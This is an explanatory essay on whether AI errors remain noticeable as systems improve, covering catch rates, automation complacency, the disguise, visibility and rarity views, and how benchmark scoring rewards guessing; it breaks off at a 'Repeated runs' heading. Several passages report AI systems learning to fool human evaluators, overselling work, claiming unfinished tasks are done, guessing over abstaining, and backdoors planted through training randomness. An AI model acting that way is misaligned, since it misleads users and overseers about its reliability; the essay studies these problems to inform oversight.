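# Whether AI errors stay visible as systems improve, and how that affects overreliance

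## What makes an AI error visible, and when reliance is too much

The harm an AI error causes depends partly on whether someone notices it. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to summarise a company's annual report. One reply breaks off in mid-sentence, repeats a paragraph and gives the year's revenue in kilograms. Another is two tidy paragraphs long and gives the profit margin as 14%, when the report says 11%. Anyone would reject the first reply, but a reader who doesn't already know the margin can find the error in the second only by checking the report.

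An *error* is an output that is wrong by a standard independent of the reader, such as an answer key, a test that code must pass, or the judgement of an expert with no time limit. If the reader's own opinion set the standard, an error that nobody noticed would not count as an error.

This definition doesn't fit everything people ask of AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also consult large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) about careers and relationships, where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Even a factual reply may be only partly right, and then the error rate depends on whether we count replies or claims. If the summary makes twenty claims and one is false, the error rate is 100% by reply and 5% by claim.

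### How errors look and whether anyone checks

How often an AI system errs, what its errors look like, and whether anyone checks for them are separate questions, though they are often conflated. A court brief cited by Ibrahim and colleagues shows the difference between the last two. In it, lawyers unknowingly included six citations to cases that a language model had made up. A made-up citation looks like a real one, so careful reading won't expose it, but searching for the case in a legal database will. The error survives unless someone runs that search and heeds the result.

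Whether a reader can spot an error also depends on what comes with the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) places tasks on a spectrum according to how easily a person can establish that an AI recommendation is correct. Its easy example is checking whether a maze has a path to the exit. If the system only answers "yes", the person has to solve the maze to check, but if it also draws the path, the person can quickly trace it and notice if it runs through a wall (though another path may still exist). The hard example is a system that classifies film reviews and highlights the words that most influenced its verdict. It labels a review positive and highlights real praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong".

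People may miss even a visible sign of trouble. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists poor interfaces and too little time, attention, motivation or training among the reasons.

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a person recognises as wrong. A *miss* is a wrong output that a person accepts as right. The catch rate mixes the look of the errors with the diligence of the checker, and it helps to split it:

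catch rate = share of errors that someone checks × share of checked errors that the check exposes

People catch 40% of wrong outputs if they check half of them and the check exposes 80% of those, or if they check all of them and the check exposes only 40%. Telling people to check more would help only in the first case. In the second, they need more time, more expertise or better tools.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

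Most research on reliance treats the AI output as advice that a person accepts or rejects. This gives four outcomes, depending on whether the advice is correct and whether the person accepts it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance (a miss) | Appropriate rejection (a catch) |

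In the broad sense, *overreliance* means accepting or acting on AI output more than its reliability warrants, and *underreliance* means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Experimenters usually narrow overreliance to the lower left cell of the table above, because they can count it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no consensus on measures. Ten of the studies used that simple table, and another ten also considered the person's answer before seeing the advice. Under this stricter scheme, set out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), overreliance occurs only when a person who was right at first switches to wrong advice. Someone who was wrong at first and then received equally wrong advice isn't counted, because the advice changed nothing.

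The choice can greatly change the reported rate of overreliance. In a hypothetical set of 100 pieces of wrong advice, the person had already reached the same wrong answer in 30 cases and keeps it. In the other 70, the person was right at first but switches to the wrong answer 14 times. The simple table gives an overreliance rate of 44% (44 of 100), while the stricter scheme gives 20% (14 of 70).

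Fok and Weld's deeper objection is that the table grades people by outcomes. Two loan applications may be identical on paper and receive identical advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice would then count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If that person is unsure, deferring to the system is clearly sensible, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when the person defers to whichever party is more likely to be right.

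Their argument is sound about blame, since a single miss does not prove that someone overrelied in the broad sense. But the miss can still do harm. Someone who defers on the basis of past performance alone can never catch an error, so, as they acknowledge, the person and the system together will do no better than the better of the two alone. Measuring how many errors get through still requires counting outcomes.

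With language models, it is also harder to tell whether a person has accepted or rejected an output. A person may take the argument from a reply but not its recommendation, reword half of a draft, or form a view over twenty exchanges without a clear moment of acceptance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output remains in the person's final text, or whether the person achieved their goal. The table works best where an output is short and someone can mark it right or wrong.

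### Why a catch rate needs a second number

A person who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. To tell discernment from mere suspicion, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory separates *sensitivity*, or how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones, from the *criterion*, or how much evidence of a fault they need before they reject. In the standard version,

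sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

where the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejects, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. One checker catches 80% of the errors and rejects 20% of the right outputs. A second, more suspicious checker catches 95% of the errors and rejects about 48% of the right outputs. Both have the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.7), so they are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The second catches seven or eight more errors but also rejects about 270 more right outputs. Comparing only their catch rates would make the second checker look much better.

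Some studies define "hit" and "false alarm" differently, which makes them easy to misread when compared. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a "hit" is rejecting an error and a "false alarm" is rejecting a correct answer. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" is accepting incorrect advice. The terms "catch" (rejecting an error), "miss" (accepting an error) and "false rejection" (rejecting a correct answer) avoid this confusion.

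### Trust, complacency and automation bias

People's reliance on a system doesn't always match their trust in it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people interact with automated systems, separates the two: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". It defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a system but not use it because they lack the time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An analyst on a deadline may use a figure from a chatbot that they doubt, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. A survey in which users report less trust in AI therefore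 can't establish that they accept fewer errors.

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of an automated system by people who have come to expect it to work. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions generally agree on three features: a person monitors an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, one of Lee and See's examples, fits this description. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew stepping in. Saying that someone checks less often than they should presupposes a correct rate of checking, which may be low for a very reliable system.

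*Automation bias* is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes from Mosier and colleagues. It leads to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same bias in clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence.

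A complacent operator checks the system too rarely, while one with automation bias treats its recommendation as a substitute for evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Either one lowers the catch rate because people properly check a smaller share of the errors, even if the errors themselves look no different.

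### How many errors get through

For any batch of outputs,

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

This gives undetected errors as a share of all outputs, and multiplying it by the number of outputs gives the number of undetected errors. For example, an older system and an improved one might each produce 1,000 outputs.

| | Older system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
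| Errors | 200 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 20 |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 30 |

These figures are invented, and researchers disagree about how the catch rate changes as systems improve, but the same calculation applies whatever the true figures are. The improved system's errors are much harder to catch, since people notice two in five, down from four in five, but fewer errors get through. If people reject no right answers, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong also falls, from 4.8% (40 of 840) to 3.1% (30 of 980).

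The improved system would let through more errors than the older system's 40 in 1,000 only if people caught fewer than 20% of its errors. Because the error rate fell to a quarter of its former level, the share of errors that people miss would have to more than quadruple, from 20% to above 80%. The improved system could do worse only because people caught so many of the older system's errors. If they had caught fewer than 75%, more than 50 would have slipped through, and no fall in the catch rate could have made the improved system worse, since it makes only 50 errors in total.

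Volume can undo the improvement more easily. If people respond to a better system by using it twice as much, it produces 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong and 60 of those errors go unnoticed. An increase in use of just over a third is enough to exceed the old total of 40 unnoticed errors. Higher stakes can also undo the improvement. Forty unnoticed errors in meeting notes may matter less than thirty in drug doses, and people tend to give a system more important tasks as they come to trust it.

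Whether errors are harder to see thus depends on the catch rate, while the number that get through also depends on the error rate and the volume of use. Evidence that errors are harder to see therefore doesn't show that more get through. More can also get through when errors are no harder to see. If the catch rate stayed at 80% while the error rate fell to 5%, more than fourfold growth in use would still push the number of undetected errors above 40.

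Users and evaluators both need to see errors, but their misses have different consequences. Users act on the output, so an error they miss may lead to a wrong dose, a false citation or a faulty program. Evaluators judge outputs to train or test a system. If they miss an error during training, the wrong answer gets a good rating, and training on that rating favours similar answers. An error missed during testing makes the measured error rate too low. If evaluators had the same catch rates as the people in the example and rejected no right answers, they would record an error rate of 16% for the older system and 2% for the improved one. That would be an eightfold improvement, when the real one was fourfold.

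## Three views of what happens to errors as AI improves

In the example of the older and the improved system, the catch rate fell from 80% to 40% while the error rate fell from 20% to 5%. The catch rate does not have to fall when the error rate does, and people who write about AI reliability expect different things. Some expect the remaining errors to look more and more like correct work (the "disguise" view). Others expect errors to stay visible, or expect people to find ways of exposing them (the "visibility" view). A third group thinks that how errors look matters less than how rare they are, because people stop checking a system that is usually right (the "rarity" view). Several writers hold more than one of these views.

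### Disguise

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), which describes the risks of the language model GPT-4, contains an early statement of the disguise view. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims that weren't in a text it had to work from. OpenAI nevertheless warned that such errors, known as hallucinations, "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because people who find a model right on subjects they know then trust it on subjects where they couldn't spot a mistake.

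Besides warning about trust, OpenAI thought the errors themselves had changed. It said GPT-4 made things up in ways that were "more convincing and believable than earlier GPT models", because the tone was authoritative or because the false claim appeared among detailed and accurate ones. An example would be a wrong profit margin in a summary whose other nineteen claims are right. OpenAI gave no measurement in that passage, so it is evidence of what OpenAI believed, not of how many errors people missed.

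Errors can become more convincing without anyone intending it, because developers can train away only the errors that a person or program has detected. To reduce false statements, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, but users flag only the errors they notice. OpenAI also used additional labelled comparisons to train its *reward model*, which predicts what people will prefer and produces a score that guides the language model's training.

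Suppose a system makes 100 errors: 60 blatant ones, which people catch 90% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which they catch 30% of the time. People catch 66 in total. The developer then removes only those 66, which leaves 6 blatant errors and 28 subtle ones. If people still catch each kind at the same rate, they will catch about 14 of the remaining 34, or 41%. The catch rate has fallen from 66% to 41% even though no error has become harder to see, and further rounds of removal would push it towards 30%.

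The same arithmetic shows a limit to the argument, because the number of unnoticed errors falls from 34 before the training to about 20 afterwards. Removing errors can't by itself increase the number that go unnoticed. That number rises only if the system makes new errors that are hard to see, its old errors become harder to see, or people check less or use the system more. Some of the filtering doesn't depend on human readers. To reduce claims that weren't in a source text, OpenAI had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in its own answers and rewrite the answers without them. This removes whatever errors GPT-4 can detect, including ones a reader might overlook.

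Training on human approval could make errors harder to see. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's rankings of several outputs. An output may rank higher because it is right or because its faults are harder to notice, and the ranking doesn't distinguish the two. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to have AI systems do AI safety research, objected that choosing strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. The commenter called this a "Goodhart" problem, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A reply called the size of the problem very unclear. But even Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and a leading optimist about checking AI work, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022): "At some point our models will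 learn to fool our human evaluators".

New errors can come from questions that a system used to decline. Users can see that a refusal is a failure. If a model declines 30 of 100 questions and its successor answers all 30, getting 20 right, the successor is more useful, but 30 visible failures have become 10 wrong answers that look like the right ones. Techzine, a trade publication, reported a related pattern from OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 model o3, which made more assertions than earlier models, and so made both more correct and more incorrect ones. OpenAI said it didn't yet know why.

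People also give better systems larger tasks, and may not be able to check the output. Redwood Research's 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems, claim to have finished when they haven't, and often make sloppy or incomplete output look good. The author, who works on AI safety, sees this mostly on harder and larger tasks, where redoing the work to check it is least practical. The post draws on personal experience, and the author did notice these faults, so they were not completely hidden.

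Even a short output can be too hard for its reader to judge. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay that credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM in its byline, describes users who judge answers in an unfamiliar field by their fluency and structure because they don't know what a good answer would look like. These users may never learn of an error, because it "leaves no obvious trace". A pilot can check a suspect alert against other instruments, but a small business owner may have nothing to check a generated spreadsheet formula against.

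### Visibility

Very capable systems can still make obvious errors. Leike notes that Go programs that outplay every human have simple exploits. If a chatbot drafts a polished legal memo and then miscounts a list of seven items, its user learns without much harm that polish doesn't guarantee accuracy. Stein cites car navigation as a precedent. Early systems sent some drivers down the wrong road and a few into lakes, but over time the maps improved and people learned when to question the directions.

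This is the GPT-4 warning in reverse. In both cases, people judge a system on tasks they understand and assume it performs similarly on tasks they don't. Errors on familiar tasks make them cautious elsewhere, and they become trusting once those errors disappear, so their trust depends largely on where the remaining errors fall. A developer who fixes the easy cases first also removes the errors that would have made users careful.

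The main argument for the visibility view works even if errors are inconspicuous, as long as checking an answer is much cheaper than producing it. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Generative AI is "notoriously unreliable", he writes, but that is tolerable where a solution is far easier to verify than to generate. Jason Wei's examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) are sudoku puzzles and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which anyone can quickly try out. (Trying it out shows whether the pages load, though, and not whether the passwords are safe.)

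Leike argues that "evaluation is easier than generation" across many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. His most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Reviewing committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time.

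Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it looks. The 94% is harder to attribute to luck, but two committees may also agree because both overlooked the same flaw. Agreement shows that reviewers respond to something in the papers, but it doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

People can also build tools that expose errors a reader would miss. A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can find a fault in code that looks correct, if the test covers the faulty part. A small checking program can verify every step of a formal proof about software. But such a proof shows only that the software meets its written specification. People still have to write the right specification, which may take as much work as writing the software.

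When a system declines to answer, users can see where it is weak. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave 490 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions than the older one, and only 20 fewer right ones. So newer models don't necessarily answer questions that older ones declined. But when the newer model did answer, it was wrong more than half the time (26 of 48), so the fact that it answered is a poor sign that the answer is right.

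In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI mentioned early studies suggesting that the model's hedging could increase overreliance, because users came to trust its cautious manner. OpenAI added that users might pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time.

For work that is too hard for people to check unaided, Leike proposes AI critics. One model produces the work, another lists possible flaws, and a person decides whether each one is real, which is easier than finding them. He was encouraged by an experiment in which such help led people to find 50% more flaws. If evaluation is easier than generation, he argues, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI that does the work, which would let people keep supervising AI systems on increasingly hard tasks.

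### Is checking really easier than producing?

The standard objection is that checking is easier than doing only for some kinds of work, and that people tend to choose their examples from those kinds. Leike cites most computer scientists' belief that P ≠ NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. If the classes differ, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. But every problem in NP has quickly checkable solutions by definition, so examples from NP can't show that checking is easy in general. Everyday examples may be skewed in the same way, because people prefer to buy and delegate what they can judge.

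Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Ordinary buyers can't measure what is in a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, and he notes that low-quality products often flood such markets. He also warns that work may be much harder to evaluate when its maker is trying to deceive. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would approve the training code. If a reviewer can't safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

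The disagreement arises partly because "checking" can mean two things. Confirming that a program has a security hole is usually easy once someone has pointed to the faulty line. It is much harder to confirm that the program has no holes, because the reviewer has to consider every part of it and every input. A user who wants to know whether an answer is right faces the harder task. AI critics help by pointing to specific flaws that the user can then check more easily, but a critic that finds nothing may have missed a flaw.

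Another part of the disagreement comes from confusing "easier" with "easy". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes his disagreements with Paul Christiano, a fellow researcher. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks verification is "easy" in some general sense, which is a stronger claim than saying it is easier than generation. If verification were easy, Wentworth reasons, people could safely delegate almost anything. Someone on the other side can reply that verification only needs to be easier than generation. A refrigerator may have flaws its buyer never notices, but buying it is still a good decision unless building a better one would be easier than spotting those flaws.

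That is a good reason to delegate, but a weaker reason to expect errors to be caught. A job that takes 100 hours to do and 50 hours to check satisfies Leike's principle, yet few people would spend 50 hours checking it. For people to catch errors, checking has to be quick enough that they actually do it.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike again grants that encryption and signatures are exceptions but claims that the principle holds for academic research, including research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a middle position, arguing that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. This seems the most defensible reading of the examples on both sides, because Sudoku solutions, supplements and secretly sabotaged code differ too much for a single rule about checking to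 be much use.

### Rarity

The rarity view concerns whether people check at all. Bainbridge made the classic case for it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the rest, which often includes watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

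People are bad at monitoring systems that rarely fail. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm could do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. She argued that operators won't monitor automatic systems effectively "if they have been operating acceptably for a long period". Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

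A deeper problem, Bainbridge argued, is that the operator can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them. Organisations install the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Meanwhile, the operator's own skills fade from lack of use. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

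The half-hour limit on attention doesn't apply directly to chatbot users. Unlike control-room operators, they receive replies one at a time and decide after each one whether to check it. The limit applies better to people who oversee AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human input. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen compares these overseers to control-room operators. He argues that when an agent rarely makes errors, its overseer sees very little happen, so some errors will get past even a person whose whole job is to find them. An automatic error detector would lower the error rate further, but its own failures would probably go unnoticed.

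Learning from experience does carry over to chatbots. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which users check less because past experience suggests that checking is unnecessary. More reliable systems may therefore make the effect worse. Stein also admits that checking less is often efficient, since verifying an AI output can take longer than producing it. This account fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, because attention given to a reliable system has to come from some other task.

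A simple calculation shows how far sensible behaviour can take this. Suppose checking an output takes two minutes and exposes 80% of errors, a caught error costs nothing more, and an error that gets through costs an hour. Checking pays when

error rate × 80% × 60 minutes > 2 minutes

which means an error rate above about 4.2%. If the system errs 5% of the time, a sensible user checks everything, and 1% of outputs are undetected errors. If the developer lowers the error rate to 4%, the same user sensibly stops checking, and 4% of outputs are undetected errors. A small improvement in the system has quadrupled the errors that get through.

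The user is still slightly better off, because checking time plus losses falls from an average of 2.6 minutes per output to 2.4. But if the losses fall on a client, the client's average loss rises from 0.6 to 2.4 minutes per output while the user saves two minutes of checking. The effect on undetected errors also depends on the user checking either everything or nothing. A user who could tell which outputs were risky might check only those and still catch most of the errors, so stated uncertainty matters to the rarity view as well.

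### Writers who combine the views

The three views concern different influences on the share of errors that people catch. People check a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and their checks expose fewer of them when the errors are well disguised. Better tools can help checks expose more errors and, by making checks easier, can also lead people to check more often.

Each of the two losses can also make the other worse. If a system errs 10% of the time and a user catches only half the errors, the user has reason to think it errs 5% of the time. The user then checks less and catches even fewer errors. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI expected overreliance to increase with capability, because users are less likely to challenge a model's responses as mistakes become harder to detect and trust in the model grows.

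Ibrahim and colleagues combine the views in a similar way. Language models present made-up facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones, so users take fluency as a sign of reliability. Users may also accept output without checking it when a task demands more time or mental capacity than they have. Friedrichsen expects errors to become rarer and adds that a system's overconfident presentation makes them harder to spot.

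Bainbridge wrote about attention, but she was also an early advocate of designing for visibility. She pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so she argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Leike expects models to learn to fool unaided evaluators but thinks that good tools can keep people ahead for long enough to be useful.

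### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about what researchers will find as systems improve.

| View | Look of wrong answers | Catch rate as errors grow rarer | Effect of aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | More like right answers | Falls, even among people who check every output | Large for tests and proofs; small for aids that leave the reader to judge what sounds plausible |
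| Visibility | Some stay blatant, and checks can expose many of the rest | Holds steady, or rises as tools improve | Large wherever checking is much cheaper than producing |
| Rarity | No particular change | Falls, even for errors that look the same as before | Fades as people stop attending to the aid, unless it works without their attention |

Researchers could test the disguise view by mixing wrong answers from older and newer systems with right ones, in the same proportions, and asking people to judge every answer. If people caught the newer systems' errors just as often, that would count against the view. The questions would have to be equally hard. Newer systems may fail mainly on hard questions, where people might miss errors because the subject is difficult rather than because the answer is persuasive.

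The visibility view would be harder to defend if experts with enough time and good tools still missed most errors, if AI critics raised so many false alarms that people became no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or if work that passed its tests often proved faulty in use.

The most direct test of the rarity view is to show people the same errors at different frequencies. If people who see one error in a hundred outputs catch the same share of errors as people who see one in five, and still do after weeks of use, then rarity isn't why people miss them.

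Counts of real incidents don't distinguish the three views as clearly. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. They found that the number of incidents involving overreliance had grown as AI use spread, while their share of all incidents had stayed fairly steady over the past decade. An increase in incidents as use grows is consistent with all three views, and errors that nobody notices go unreported.

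## How reliability is measured and what the figures miss

All three views assume that AI systems make fewer mistakes than they used to. The size of the improvement depends on how evaluators measure it. They can count right answers or wrong ones, compare results with the system's stated confidence, or run the same task several times. A new model may do better than its predecessor on one of these measures and worse on another.

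### Accuracy and abstention

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. It is easy to compute, and most published tests of language models report it. But a refusal, a reply that breaks off and a confident falsehood all score zero, although a user would notice the first two at once. Accuracy also makes progress near the top of the scale look small, even though a rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors.

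Many evaluators therefore separately count right answers, wrong answers and *abstentions* (replies in which the system declines or says it doesn't know). A study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, which the next section covers, used this method. Counting this way also clearly distinguishes o4-mini from gpt-5-thinking-mini, whose accuracy on SimpleQA was nearly the same.

Accuracy can also rise along with errors, as the disguise view predicts. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's results on PersonQA, its internal test of questions about people. The model o3 got 59% right, against 47% for the earlier o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, against 16% for o1. If no reply was counted as both right and hallucinated, the share that was neither fell from 37% to 8%.

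The three categories are still crude. They don't account for severity, so a wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong drug dose. OpenAI also concedes in the 2025 preprint on hallucination that a model can signal doubt in other ways, such as hedging, omitting a detail it is unsure of or asking a question.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy scores encourage errors that those scores don't record. The *Nature* article is the published version of an earlier preprint.

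A language model first learns to predict text, and some facts appear too rarely in that text for it to learn them. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, in a simplified setting, the model's hallucination rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often.

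Later training can teach the model to say "I don't know". But developers choose methods and models partly by their test scores, and on most tests "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) reviewed in the preprint, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know".

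A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, then a model with probability p of being right can expect

score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining or answering wrongly, a guess with a 30% chance of being correct scores 0.3 points on average, so guessing beats abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points. With a penalty of L points, answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

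| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Exam boards have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They call this an "open rubric".

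They tried it on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucination: the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they conflict. Under ordinary scoring, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the technique beat the plain model at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead, so that result is for a different technique.)

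Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though its instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. All four models were therefore overconfident even when told the penalty for a wrong answer.

The experiment shows that scoring rules can decide whether a technique looks good, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but don't separate the two empirically. The paper's own experiment compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but the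 honest reply is different for each kind of question.

Whether evaluators should tell a system about the penalty for errors depends on what they want to measure. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores products that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points per error, so a product should answer only if it is at least 80% confident. The products aren't told about the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how often they abstain as sold. This makes it the more relevant test for overreliance, since few users tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. Under the same scoring, the SimpleQA results work out at −0.82 points per question for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −2.76 for o4-mini.

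Scoring also affects which model looks best. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied six scoring schemes from education research to 31 models on three multiple-choice tests. Many of the schemes changed the ranking more than rewording the instructions did. The scheme that best predicted which models users prefer lets a model keep trying until it answers correctly. But if users miss errors, a scheme can match their preferences without measuring errors well.

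### Whether confidence points to the errors

A system that can't avoid errors could still warn users about them. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Evaluators usually group answers by stated confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

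Good calibration doesn't necessarily help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose two systems each give 100 answers, ten of them wrong. The first assigns 90% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 100% confidence to 80 answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other 20, half of them right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but to be sure of finding all ten errors, a user would have to check all 100 of the first system's answers and only 20 of the second's.

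*Discrimination* measures this difference as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The flat system scores 50%, the same as chance, and the selective one about 94%. The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the flat system scores 0.09 and the selective one 0.05.

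In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured all three for AI agents. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. In the second, the airline tasks of τ-bench, the agent handles customer requests such as refunds and booking changes. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was.

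Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA's more open-ended tasks, newer agents therefore gave a more accurate idea of how often they fail, but not of which results to distrust. Users who want to check only the risky outputs would have trouble identifying them.

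*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that when developers also use right-or-wrong scoring as a training reward, it often makes calibration worse and can increase wrong answers in other subject areas, because it doesn't penalise guesses. It proposes having the model state its confidence and adding a Brier score to the reward. Wrong answers then lose more points when the model is more confident, with a loss of 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

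### Repeated runs

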